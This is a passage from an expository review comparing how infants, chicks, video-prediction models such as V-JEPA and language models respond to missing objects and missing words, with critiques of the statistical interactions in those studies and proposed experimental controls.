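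### Pupil size at 18 and 10 months

Pätzold and Liszkowski ran the full crossed design with 19 infants aged 18 months. After the toy stopped in the doorway or traveled out of sight, the door stayed closed for two seconds and then opened to show the toy or an empty space. Each infant watched up to 16 videos, up to four for each combination. The researchers matched the brightness of the empty doorway to the average brightness of the four toys. They then measured how much the infants' pupils changed in size over one second, compared with their size while the door was closed. They repeated the experiment with 28 infants aged 10 months.

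The pupils shrank in every condition, so a figure closer to zero means a wider pupil. The last three rows are calculated from the four means above them.

| | 18 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Toy stayed, doorway empty (missing object) | −0.0341 | −0.0390 |
| Toy left, doorway empty | −0.0535 | −0.0385 |
| Toy stayed, toy in doorway | −0.0700 | −0.0825 |
| Toy left, toy in doorway (unexpected appearance) | −0.0817 | −0.0986 |
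| Effect of history on the response to the empty doorway | 0.0194 | −0.0005 |
| Effect of history on the response to the toy | 0.0117 | 0.0161 |
| Difference of differences | 0.0077 | −0.0166 |

At 18 months, the infants' pupils were reliably wider when the toy was missing than when it had left beforehand (*p* = 0.005). Their pupils were narrower for an unexpected toy than for an expected one, but not reliably (*p* = 0.139). Pätzold and Liszkowski conclude that 18-month-olds represent a hidden toy but not an "empty set", at least not spontaneously.

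They also classified each trial by its outcome and by whether that outcome was expected, and they report a significant interaction between the two (*p* = 0.002). This interaction is the extra response to a missing toy minus the extra response to an unexpected toy, or 0.0194 − (−0.0117) = 0.0311. In the notation above it equals 2*a* + *m* − *u*, the sum of the two effects of history. It will be large whenever pupils are wider after the toy stayed, whatever the door reveals. It is easy to mistake for the difference of differences, which corresponds to what they call the main effect of expectation and was not significant.

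The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported interaction suggests. If an unexpected appearance never makes pupils narrower, the means, taken at face value, imply that *a* is at least 0.0117, which leaves at most 0.0077 for surprise at the missing toy. But the effect on the response to the toy was not reliable, so *a* may instead be zero and the whole 0.0194 may be surprise, and the experiment cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

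Pätzold and Liszkowski checked that pupils were about the same size after both histories while the door was still closed (4.83 millimeters after the toy stayed and 4.87 after it left). This counts against a large difference in alertness, but even the small difference could affect the later scores, which are relative to these baselines. If the scores are proportions, a baseline smaller by 0.04 millimeters would add about 0.008 to both scores in the "stays" history.

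The 10-month-olds showed no sign of noticing that the toy was missing. Their pupils did respond differently to a toy and an empty doorway, so the measure could detect at least that difference. Their pupils were also wider for an expected toy than for an unexpected one (*p* = 0.038), but Pätzold and Liszkowski think this effect may be spurious. It goes in the same direction as the unreliable effect at 18 months, which is another reason to take *a* seriously. The test of whether the missing-toy effect changed with age gave *p* = 0.070, so it is uncertain whether the two ages differ.

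Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that young infants do not automatically represent a hidden object unless something makes it relevant, such as a chance to reach for it or another person's interest in it. A later result fits this. Manea, Askitis, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Altercententric interference vs. bias in 7.5 month-old infants*, showed infants a ball that rolled behind a screen while somebody watched. When the screen came down, the space behind it was always empty. The infants' pupils were wider overall if the ball should have been there than if it had rolled away. The study was preregistered, which makes the result more credible. But because the space was always empty, the comparison again gives *a* + *m*. Together with the gamma activity at 6 and 8 months, the result suggests that the doorway task failed to reveal an ability that many 10-month-olds have.

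### Week-old chicks and the left eye

Infants' failure to respond to unexpected appearances does not show that representing absence requires language. Szabó and colleagues looked for such a representation in 8-day-old chicks. Each chick had grown up with a red cylinder hanging in its cage and had imprinted on it as a companion. In the test, the chick put its head through a hole and watched an experimenter move an identical cylinder on a thread around an arena. A hidden door in the floor let the experimenter remove or replace the cylinder behind a screen. When the screen came down, the chick had about 30 seconds to look.

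The researchers measured looking time and also which eye the chick used. Birds with eyes on the sides of their heads tend to inspect new things with the left eye, which mainly feeds the right side of the brain. The eye index is

$$\frac{\text{left} - \text{right}}{\text{left} + \text{right}}$$

where "left" and "right" are the times spent looking with each eye alone. An index of 0.193, for example, means that the left eye accounted for about 60% of this time. Szabó and colleagues expected both violations to increase left-eye use.

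In Experiment 1, 27 chicks saw trials that ended with an empty space. They looked for 15.4 seconds if the cylinder should have been there and 12.7 seconds if it had left. In Experiment 2, another 28 chicks saw trials that ended with the cylinder in view. They looked for 12.9 seconds if it had left and 14.6 seconds if it had stayed. Eye use followed a different pattern, with the chicks favoring the left eye when the cylinder appeared unexpectedly (0.193) but not when it appeared as expected (−0.054) or when it was missing.

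So looking time seemed to reflect missing objects, and eye use seemed to reflect unexpected appearances. But no comparison within a single experiment was significant (*p* = 0.078 for looking at the empty space and 0.091 for eye use with the cylinder in view). The paper relies on interactions between experiment and expectedness, which have the same problem as the interaction in the pupil study. History changed looking time by 2.75 seconds for the empty space and 1.65 seconds for the cylinder, a difference of only 1.1 seconds. The interaction adds the two effects, so it may mean only that chicks looked longer at anything after the cylinder had stayed. The interaction for eye use may likewise mean only that they used the left eye more after the cylinder had left. Different chicks saw the two outcomes, and the screen began flat on the floor only in Experiment 2, so this was not a strict crossed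 design.

### Whether the chicks remembered a picture of the floor

In Experiment 2, the chicks saw the bare floor after the cylinder left and before the screen went up. They could have remembered how the floor looked and noticed that the final scene did not match, without thinking that the cylinder was absent.

Experiment 3, with 31 chicks, removed that opportunity. The screen was already up when each trial began. The cylinder went behind it, came out again and left the arena, and the experimenter then secretly put it back behind the screen. To expect an empty space, a chick had to work out from the cylinder's movements that nothing remained there. In the comparison trials, the cylinder came partly out and then went back, to keep the movements similar.

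Experiment 4 tested whether chicks were only following the cylinder to its new location. This time, 22 chicks saw a green cylinder go behind the screen and then leave, and the screen came down to reveal the red one. A chick that was only tracking the green cylinder would have no reason to be surprised.

Szabó and colleagues analyzed the two experiments together and found that the chicks used the left eye more for unexpected appearances than for expected ones (0.087 against −0.045, *p* = 0.044). Only females showed this difference (0.189 against −0.133). Adding Experiment 2 gave a similar result, and the size of the effect did not differ detectably among the three experiments.

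Experiment 3 is good evidence against the remembered-picture explanation. The chicks had seen the floor during a warm-up, but that memory was the same for both kinds of trial. Every test trial also ended with the cylinder in view, so by the second trial a chick's latest picture of the space behind the screen included the cylinder. However, the evidence comes from a pooled analysis, and groups of 22 to 31 chicks give little power to detect that one experiment differed from the others.

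Experiment 4 is less convincing. In its surprising trials, a green cylinder went in and a red one came into view, while in the ordinary trials the cylinder was red throughout. The left eye is supposed to respond to novelty, so a chick that noticed only the color change might have produced the same result.

### A new record or an expectation of absence

The most serious alternative explanation is that the chicks had no record of anything behind the screen after the cylinder left. If the cylinder stayed, the chick would still have a record of it and would recognize it when the screen came down. A chick that had dropped its record because the cylinder left would have to inspect whatever it saw as something new. Eye use would then differ between the two cases even if the chicks had never expected an absence.

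Szabó and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting this explanation. In earlier experiments, eye preference depended on which object a chick was looking at, not on whether an object was present. Forming a record of an object takes a fraction of a second, but they measured behavior over half a minute. They also see no reason why such a basic process should differ between the sexes. These points make the alternative less likely, but they do not exclude it. A chick may spend a long time examining an object because it has just formed a new record of it. The argument about sex also depends on the finding that males and females differ, which has its own difficulties.

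Szabó and colleagues suggest that females were more interested in a familiar companion and so followed its movements more closely. In a public review of their paper, one reviewer points out that females in earlier studies used the right eye for companions and the left for new objects, so they should have preferred the right eye if the cylinder was a companion. Szabó and colleagues answer that the females took the returning cylinder for a stranger because they had represented its place as empty. That is possible, but it assumes that the females represented absence, which the experiment was meant to establish. The reviewer proposes comparing social with nonsocial objects to test this.

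Adding a neutral history, in which the chick sees no object go behind the screen and none leave, would test the alternative more directly, because the chick would have no specific reason to expect either outcome. A chick that expects an absence should respond more strongly to a cylinder after watching it leave than after the neutral history, whereas one that has merely dropped its record of the cylinder should respond the same way in both cases. A neutral history would also help in any other test with two histories, including one on a language model, because comparing an unexpected appearance only with an expected one cannot distinguish expecting no object from having no expectation.

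These results also fit the argument that surprise at a missing object shows a representation of the object, not of its absence. If noticing that a toy is missing required the ability to expect an absence, infants who respond to disappearances should also respond to appearances, and 8-month-olds do not. The chicks' results are consistent with this, since different measures seemed to detect missing objects and unexpected appearances, but the interactions were weak, so they add little to the infant evidence. The chick experiments, especially Experiment 3, do provide suggestive evidence that an animal without language can expect an absence.

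### Toddlers who can use an empty cup

Infants might represent absence when it is useful to them, even if an unexpected toy does not surprise them. Szabó and Kovács (2025), in *Do early meanings of negation map onto a fully-fledged negation concept*, hid a toy in one of two cups and gave Hungarian infants a verbal clue about the empty one. The clue used either *nincsen*, which says that something is not there, or *nem*, which denies a statement (as in "it is not here"). At 18 months, infants chose the right cup 66% of the time with *nincsen* and 61% with *nem*, where guessing would give 50%. Infants of 15 months were at chance with both.

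The 15-month-olds did much better without words. When the experimenter tipped up the empty cup to show the inside and put it back, the infants chose the other cup 70% of the time. They must have kept something in mind about the empty cup once it was upright again. But they could have succeeded by remembering to avoid a cup that had looked empty. This is similar to the explanation that Experiment 3 with the chicks was designed to rule out, in which the chicks remembered the floor.

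Szabó and Kovács leave open what kind of representation the infants used. They mention the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's proposal that animals without language may have a limited "protonegation". An animal may treat "present" and "absent" as alternatives, exactly one of which holds, and infer one by ruling out the other, without a general concept of "not" that it could apply to any thought.

The two-cup task also makes absence easier to understand, because a child who hears that the toy is not in one cup can think of it as being in the other. In her dissertation, Szabó tested children between 15 and 24 months old on sentences that implied only that nothing was there. The children took longer to understand these than sentences that pointed to another hiding place.

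## Video models shown an object that fails to reappear

Researchers first applied the violation-of-expectation method to machines by testing models that predict video. They show a model two matched films, one in which a hidden object comes back into view as it should and one in which it doesn't. Instead of looking time, they compare the model's prediction error on the two films, which is the distance between what it predicts and what the film shows next. Researchers can compute this error separately for every moment and every part of the picture. But it also depends on how hard a scene is to predict, which creates a particular problem for missing objects.

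### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

A video model receives a few frames, called the context, and predicts what comes next. Some models predict the pixels themselves. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA, turn each stretch of video into an encoding, a long list of numbers that summarizes what it contains, and predict the encoding of the next stretch. Meta trained V-JEPA on ordinary videos, without labels marking which events are possible, by hiding parts of the picture and adjusting the model to predict the encodings of those parts.

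Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measure the error at time *t* as

$$E_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

where *ẑ*<sub>t</sub> is the predicted encoding, *z*<sub>t</sub> is the encoding of the frames that the film then shows, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. They move the context along the film and take either the average or the maximum of these errors. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, give the score for a pair of films as

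$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

A positive score counts as a correct judgment, so a model that responds at random is right about half the time.

V-JEPA's error is hard to interpret without a matched film for comparison, because it jumps whenever an object enters the scene, even if nothing impossible happens. In the object-permanence films that Garrido and colleagues used, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible films and 0.56 for possible ones. The difference within a pair averaged only 0.0078, less than the standard deviation among films of either kind (0.012 and 0.016). The maximum error worked better than the average for judging a film by itself, because it depends only on the most surprising moment and not on how complicated the rest of the film is.

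### Matched films and models that track objects

Riochet and colleagues introduced IntPhys, an early set of such films, in 2018. It has 15,000 films of possible events for training and 3,960 films for development and testing, according to *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues, 2021). The test films come in groups of four, two possible and two impossible. For object permanence, each group covers every combination of an object being present or absent at the start and present or absent at the end, which is the crossed design used with infants and chicks. The first models tested did better than chance but much worse than adults.

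ADEPT (Smith and colleagues, 2019) is both a model and a set of films. The model turns the frames into a description of the objects, runs a physics simulator to predict where they will be, and compares the prediction with the film. Its responses resembled adults' judgments of which scenes were surprising, and when. But Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, point out that object permanence is built into the simulator. ADEPT is therefore most useful for checking the measure, because it shows that prediction error can detect a missing object in a system that certainly keeps track of hidden ones. Sirois and Jackson's pupil study lacked this kind of check.

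PLATO, which Piloto and colleagues published in 2022, learned how objects move instead of relying on a simulator. But its developers supplied masks marking which pixels belonged to each object, so it did not have to find the objects or match them from frame to frame. Traub and colleagues add that PLATO had access to its encodings of all earlier frames, and that its videos hid objects only briefly. Its success showed that a network can learn to predict a reappearance when much of the tracking is done for it.

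*X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds a test of whether a model can allow for something it has not seen. In the basic permanence films, a wall comes down in front of bare ground, three cubes fall behind it, and the wall rises to reveal fewer than three. In a second version, the wall is there from the start, either two or three cubes fall behind it, and it always rises to reveal three. Both endings are possible because a cube may already have been behind the wall, so when the two films are compared, an ideal model should have the larger error on each about half the time.

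Dai and colleagues recognize that this makes a score of 50% ambiguous, since a model with no understanding would also get it. For collisions and blocked balls, they resolve the ambiguity by adding a third version in which the wall lifts again to show what is behind it, but they have no third version for permanence. They could have tested a truly unexpected appearance by showing bare ground first, then two cubes falling and three revealed, so that no hidden cube could explain the third. Without such a film, X-VoE hardly tests unexpected cubes, though it tests missing ones thoroughly. Even a simple video predictor did well on the basic films.

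Traub and colleagues built Loci-Looped, a model that was given an image of the background but no object masks, so it had to find the objects itself. It assigns each object to a "slot", a part of the network that stores what the object looks like and where it is. While an object is out of sight, the model can update the slot from its own predictions instead of from the film. In the ADEPT "vanish" films, two objects enter from opposite sides and pass behind a large screen, but only one comes out. Later the screen falls over, and the other object is not behind it.

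For these films, Traub and colleagues did not average the error over the whole picture. They measured it only where the model predicted that the object would be visible:

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\left[(I - \hat{R})\,M_k\right]^2}{\sum_{i,j} M_k}$$

Here *I* is the frame shown, *R̂* is the predicted frame, and *M*<sub>k</sub> marks the pixels *i*, *j* where the model predicts object *k* will be visible. Dividing by the sum of *M*<sub>k</sub> keeps large objects from producing larger errors just because of their size.

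Across 11 films, the error was higher than in control films both when the object failed to come out (*p* = 0.047) and when the screen fell (*p* < 0.001). The first result is weak because its *p*-value comes from a one-sided test. The analysis also included only slots that had tracked their objects accurately. The object's stored position can also be read from the slot. When the object failed to come out, that position tended to stay behind the screen until the screen fell. The model had seen no object vanish during training. Like the gamma activity in infants, this is evidence of a record that exists before the outcome, and the record includes the object's expected position.

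### V-JEPA on simple and complicated films

V-JEPA has no slots, masks or simulator, so it is less clear whether it responds to missing objects. Garrido and colleagues tested it on the smaller, public part of IntPhys, on GRASP, which is also animated, and on InfLevel, which consists of real videos. Over all the physical properties in each set, the best version judged 98% of pairs correctly on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. For object permanence alone, they compared five trained networks of a smaller version with 20 untrained ones. The untrained networks are a useful control because some pairs contain accidental differences that even a random network can pick up.

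| Object-permanence films | V-JEPA, trained | V-JEPA, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

All three differences are reliable. The researchers chose the length of context that gave the best result for each property, but V-JEPA's scores changed little when the length was fixed. So training on ordinary video is enough to make V-JEPA's predictions depend on objects that are no longer visible, at least in simple films with short gaps.

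It is less clear how far this applies to missing objects, because Garrido and colleagues define object permanence to cover both objects that vanish and objects that appear from nowhere. Eight-month-olds responded only to objects that vanished. If half the pairs in a test were of each kind, a model that was always right about one kind and guessed at the other would score 75%. The IntPhys score is too high for that, since even a model with a perfect score on one kind would need at least 71.4% on the other. The scores for GRASP and InfLevel are low enough that V-JEPA might have responded to only one kind. Researchers could settle this by reporting scores for the two kinds separately.

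Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made a harder test of 1,416 films with realistic scenery. They kept the groups of four but hid objects for longer, in some films by moving the camera away and back. They tested models that predict video and also multimodal language models, which take in video and answer questions in text. Their permanence figures are:

| | Fixed camera | Moving camera |
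|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Cosmos (predicts an encoding made for generating images) | 51.9% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 64.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o (answers in text) | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| People | 100% | 99.3% |

Each model's figure in each column is the best from several settings, which raises it. The sets are also small. The video predictors' percentages are consistent with 52 pairs for the fixed camera and 68 for the moving one, and with so few pairs, random guessing would often score anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Only V-JEPA's result with the moving camera is clearly outside that range. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what later ones can do.

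V-JEPA's overall accuracy was 98% on IntPhys and 54% on IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues think memory is one reason for the drop, which seems plausible because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. If the object was last in view before that window begins, the model has no information about it when the hiding place comes back into view. Like an infant who has forgotten the toy, it then has no expectation either way. A low score on long videos therefore does not show that the model would fail to detect the disappearance of an object it still had a record of.

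*LeWorldModel* is a smaller predictor that learns from video and from the actions of whoever is moving the objects. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested it on videos in which an object suddenly moved to a random place or changed color. The sudden move reliably raised the prediction error in all three environments, but the color change did not. This is evidence that the model's predictions are more sensitive to where things are than to how they look. The test does not measure object permanence, because the researchers never removed an object. An object that jumps disappears from one place and appears in another, and a single error for the whole picture cannot separate the two. The jump also happens in plain view, so the model does not need to keep a record of anything hidden.

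### Measuring error where the violation is

The area where an object is missing may be a small part of the frame. The version of V-JEPA that Xu and Cai trained divides each frame into 196 patches. If the object should cover four of them, 98% of the values in a frame-wide average come from patches where nothing is missing. The average may then hide even a large error in those four patches, and a chance difference elsewhere may determine the score.

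Xu and Cai therefore marked where and when each violation becomes visible. The violation begins at the first frame in which the object looks different in the two films, and its region is the pixels where the object's two outlines differ. For a missing object, this region is where the object should have been. They then computed the score globally, over the whole picture, and locally, over only the patches overlapping the region.

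They applied both measures to the films made for PLATO, using a V-JEPA model that they were training on videos from cameras worn by young children. After 10,000 training steps, the results for the 150 pairs were:

| | Global score correct | Global score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local score correct | 47 | 24 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In one of them, the local score was 0.0691 and the global score was −0.0169, so averaging over the whole picture hid a correct response. In another, the global score was barely positive (0.000739), so the usual method would credit the model with detecting the violation, but the local score, which is based on the error at the violation itself, was −0.0318.

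This model did no better than chance by either measure. It got 71 pairs right by the local measure (47%) and 66 by the global one (44%). The disagreement between the measures is good evidence that they are not interchangeable, but with accuracy this low, it does not show that the local measure reveals knowledge the global one misses.

The 28.7% rate is not stable either. The measures agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% after 12,000 steps and 89% again at the end. The network had learned nothing before training, so the high agreement at that stage means only that the two scores pointed the same way. Xu and Cai also report that the local score grew during training, but they averaged it only over pairs that were correct on both measures. The increase shows that correct responses became stronger, but accuracy on these films stayed near 50%.

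Restricting the score to the marked region raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. On films about continuous motion, V-JEPA's accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%, while a model trained on recordings from three children fell from about 80% to 54%. Xu and Cai treat error outside the marked region as a possible source of false successes. That is reasonable when the background differs by chance, but the encoding of one patch can also depend on the contents of others, so a missing object may change the error some distance away. In the most extensively trained models, the differences did spread beyond the marked patches. Xu and Cai recommend reporting both scores, which is safer than relying on either one.

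### When a disappearance lowers the error

The local score was wrong for 79 of the 150 pairs (19 + 60), meaning the model predicted the violation region at least as well in the impossible film as in the possible one. Xu and Cai show the same reversal in a pair from IntPhys, where three of the four models had the larger error for the possible film. They suggest that the object's motion, which appeared only in the possible film, was hard to predict, but they have not tested this.

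If it is right, missing objects are especially likely to produce a reversal. When an object fails to reappear, the possible film contains a moving object and the impossible film only background, which usually changes little and is easy to predict. Let *v* be the extra error that a visible object causes by itself, and as before let *m* be the extra response to a missing object and *u* the extra response to an unexpected appearance. If the two films in each pair begin in the same way, the scores are

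$$S_{\text{missing object}} = m - v$$

$$S_{\text{unexpected appearance}} = u + v$$

Suppose a missing object adds 0.03 to the error but the visible object adds 0.05. The score for the missing object is −0.02, so a real response is counted as a failure. A model with no expectations would score +0.05 for an unexpected appearance, which would be counted as a success. This bias toward unexpected appearances is the opposite of the one in 8-month-olds.

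With a balanced set of films, a model with *m* = *u* = 0 would score 50% overall, as it should, but its separate results would be misleading because it would be wrong about every missing object and right about every appearance. The model in the example would also score 50% overall if its *u* were also 0.03, even though it responds to both violations. Localizing the score does not help either, because one film has an object in the marked region and the other has none, so localizing concentrates *v* as much as *m*.

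An experimenter could test the conjecture by keeping the disappearance the same and varying only the object's expected motion. In one version, the missing object would be expected to roll out from behind the screen at various speeds. In another, the screen would drop when the object should be standing still behind it. If motion causes the reversal, the score for a missing object should be lowest at high speeds and rise when the object would have been still. If the score stays negative for a still object, the cause may be that any object is harder to predict than a bare background.

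A second control removes *v* whatever its cause. The usual score compares two endings after the same beginning, but experimenters can instead compare the same empty place after the object has stayed and after it has left, as in the empty-stage trial. They would measure the error only from the moment the place comes into view, since the films differ before then. Any effect of the beginning itself will remain, so they still need the films that end with the object to calculate the difference of differences. Groups of four films like those in IntPhys already contain the necessary combinations, so researchers would only have to subtract across the pairs instead of within them.

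Even this control can miss a weak expectation. V-JEPA is trained to minimize the absolute difference between its predictions and the actual outcomes, so when there are two possible outcomes, the best prediction is the likelier one. If an object has a 40% chance of appearing in a patch, the best prediction is the background. An empty patch then produces no error, just as it would if the object had no chance of appearing, so comparing films cannot reveal the difference. Surprisal in a language model does not have this limitation, because it also reflects the probabilities of the less likely words.

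## Sentences with a missing word

"I know what the lion devoured yesterday" should have no object after "devoured", but "I know that the lion devoured yesterday" needs one. Sentences like these are the closest textual counterpart to the crossed design used with infants. Language models respond both when a necessary word is missing and when a word fills a place that should be empty. But a sentence can lack a word even when nothing is missing from the situation it describes, so these results need careful interpretation.

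### Fillers, gaps and the licensing interaction

Linguists call "what" in the first sentence a filler and the empty position after "devoured" a gap. The filler stands for whatever the lion devoured, but comes earlier than an object normally would. A sentence with one needs the other, and the gap must come somewhere after the filler. Experimenters use verbs such as "devour", which must have an object, because a verb like "eat" is grammatical without one, as in "I know that the lion ate yesterday".

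Wilcox, Levy, Morita and Futrell crossed the two factors in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, giving four sentences. "That" corresponds to the history in which the toy stays, because the object is still expected in its usual place, and "what" corresponds to the history in which the toy leaves. The surprisal figures here are illustrative.

| Sentence | Infant counterpart | Measured at | Surprisal (bits) |
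|---|---|---|---|
| I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday | Toy stayed, toy there | "the gazelle" | 10 |
| I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday | Toy left, toy there (unexpected appearance) | "the gazelle" | 11 |
| I know that the lion devoured yesterday | Toy stayed, stage empty (missing object) | "yesterday" | 11 |
| I know what the lion devoured yesterday | Toy left, stage empty | "yesterday" | 7 |

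The licensing interaction is the effect of "what" on the surprisal of the object, minus its effect on the surprisal of the word after the gap:

$$[S(\text{object} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{object} \mid \text{that})] - [S(\text{gap} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{gap} \mid \text{that})]$$

$$= (11 - 10) - (7 - 11) = 5 \text{ bits}$$

This is the same difference of differences used in the infant experiments. It cancels out any general effect of "what" on later words and the effect of "gazelle" being a rare word.

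The table gives measurements at the object or, if there is none, at the word after the gap, as in Wilcox, Futrell and Levy's *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2022). The 2018 experiments instead measured all four sentences at the phrase after the object or gap, and also summed surprisal over the rest of the clause. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) gives about 4 bits as typical for simple sentences of this kind when all four are measured at "yesterday".

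Wilcox and colleagues give two conditions under which a single word such as "yesterday" can stand in for the gap. The word must be impossible at that point unless there is a gap, and if there is a gap, the word must be equally likely after either opening. If both conditions hold, the 4-bit drop in the example means that the model assigns a gap 16 times as much probability after "what" as after "that".

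The two halves of the interaction, the filler's effect on gaps and its effect on objects, need not be equal. Suppose the model gives a gap a probability of 1/32 after "that" and 1/2 after "what". The gap's surprisal then falls by 4 bits, but the object's rises by only about 1 bit, because its probability falls from 31/32 to 1/2. The object stays fairly likely after "what" because the gap may come later, as in "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle with". Wilcox and colleagues found that fillers generally had a smaller effect on objects than on gaps. Eight-month-olds also respond less to an unexpected appearance than to a missing object, but in the model the difference follows from the way surprisal is calculated and from the grammar. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports the two halves separately because nearly all of an interaction may come from one of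 them.

### What the networks of 2018 had learned

The 2018 experiments tested two recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. One was trained on about a billion words of news and the other on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. Both showed a licensing interaction for gaps in place of a subject, an object or the noun after a preposition. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four showed no such interaction, because the filler was too far back.

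Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap had little effect on the interaction, but it shrank if the sentence had an earlier gap, as in "I know what devoured at sunrise". Both networks had therefore learned that one filler normally goes with one gap.

The networks were also sensitive to some syntactic islands, which are parts of a sentence where a gap is unacceptable even after a filler. An example is the clause beginning with "after" in "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian misplaced". If a network has learned this restriction, "what" should do less to make a gap probable there. The results were mixed:

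- In clauses beginning with "after", "before" or "while", the interaction shrank in both networks.
- In clauses that modify a noun, such as "the painting that depicted", it shrank in seven of eight comparisons.
- In clauses beginning with "whether", only the network trained on news clearly distinguished the island from a similar clause beginning with "that".
- Neither network learned that a gap is unacceptable in a phrase attached to a subject, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction".

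Wilcox and colleagues tested whether the interaction is smaller inside islands only because complicated clauses disrupt whatever a network has stored. They used sentences such as "The actress got mad after they insulted her performance", in which "actress" makes "her" more likely than "his". This preference was as strong inside islands as outside them, so the loss was specific to fillers and gaps.

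### A general rule or frequent patterns

Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, both transformers, and concluded that a network can learn the dependency without built-in knowledge of grammar. This challenges a well-known argument that children must be born with such knowledge because they hear too few examples to learn the rules. They also argue that the networks had not just copied frequencies, because three of the four had their strongest expectation for object gaps, even though subject gaps are almost twice as common in a sample of newspaper text.

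In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir reply that this success is limited to simple cases. They tested sentences with two gaps for one filler, such as "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". John's talking will annoy the same person he is talking to, so adding an object, as in "annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical. Across 8,064 sets of such sentences, GPT-3 preferred the grammatical version 40.9% of the time, and none of the other six models exceeded 18.1%. A model that had learned the usual pattern of one gap per filler could make this mistake, because "who" already has a gap after "talking to".

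The models might also favor "you" because it is a common word. Lan and colleagues therefore also used the difference of differences, counting a success whenever the filler raised the model's preference for a gap at all. Only GPT-3 and GPT-j, the two models with the most training text, did convincingly well. A transformer trained on Wikipedia succeeded in 14.4% of cases. After the researchers added 200 simpler sentences to its training text, some with two gaps and some with none, it succeeded in 65.5%. This suggests it had failed largely because it had seen too few examples.

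The dispute is mainly about children, who hear far less language than GPT-3 was trained on. For the question of what a model represents, the amount of text it needed matters less than Lan and colleagues' warning that it could pass even the difference-of-differences test by a shortcut. This could happen if "who" made "soon" more likely and "you" less likely anywhere in the sentence. The island results count against such a shortcut, which would work equally well inside an island.

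It may also be wrong to expect an exact rule, because people's judgments are graded too. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied gaps in the second of two joined phrases. People readily accept "I know what he looked down and saw" but not "I know what he hates art and loves", and they rate other examples in between. In 25 models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters, the licensing interaction correlated with these ratings (between 0.54 and 0.80), so the models partly reproduce the grading. Boguraev and Mahowald also say that today's models handle filler-gap sentences successfully, unlike some earlier ones.

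### The internal state that carries the expectation

Surprisal cannot show whether a model uses one mechanism for all gaps or a separate one for each type of sentence. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests for a shared mechanism by changing activations in Pythia, a family of openly available transformers.

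They began with pairs such as "I know that the man liked", which needs a continuation like "him", and "I know who the man liked", which can end with a period. Let *h*<sub>that</sub> and *h*<sub>who</sub> be the activations at the same point in the two sentences. The researchers searched for a single direction *a* along which to replace the value from one sentence with the value from the other:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{that}} + a\,a^{\top}(h_{\text{who}} - h_{\text{that}})$$

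Everything at right angles to *a* stays the same. They adjusted *a* until the model predicted a period as if it had read "who", even though the sentence it was reading still had "that".

Such a search might find a direction that only makes periods more likely, so the researchers tried the same directions on other constructions, including "It was the boy that the man liked". Directions learned from some of the seven constructions also worked on the others, significantly better than on two controls. In one control, the choice was again between a period and "him", but it depended on whether the verb was like "ran" or like "liked". The direction therefore carries information about fillers and gaps, not just punctuation.

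The intervention also worked before the model reached the verb, so the expectation of a gap is present in the activations before any word could confirm or violate it. Infants similarly show gamma activity while an object is hidden, but here the researchers also changed the activations and saw the model's prediction change.

The mechanism is shared only in part. The intervention worked better when both constructions concerned people, or both concerned things, and it carried over poorly between main and embedded clauses. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found a similar mixture in a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12. They measured how far the intervention shifted the log odds toward the other sentence's continuation:

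| Direction learned from | Tested on | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions ("What did the student read?") | Questions | 10.56 |
| Fronted objects ("The book, the author read") | Fronted objects | 9.79 |
| Fronted objects | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Fronted objects | 6.21 |

The lower figures in the last two rows show that part of the mechanism is specific to each construction. Earlier evidence that constructions share a mechanism was even weaker. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) retrained a recurrent network with extra examples of one construction, and Desai and Nair report that this did not improve its performance on the others.

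Models seem to use the same mechanism in coordination islands. Boguraev and Mahowald learned directions from simple sentences like "I saw what she got" and used them to intervene on sentences like "I saw what she went back and got". The intervention worked better on sentences for which a model's licensing interaction was larger, which suggests that islands block the usual mechanism to varying degrees.

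*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) found that directions learned from filler-gap sentences in one of seven languages also worked in the others, and worked better between languages with similar grammar. This is hard to explain if the models have only learned which English words tend to occur together. Together, the intervention results support a general mechanism whose strength depends on the construction and the words in it.

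### Why a missing word is not a missing thing

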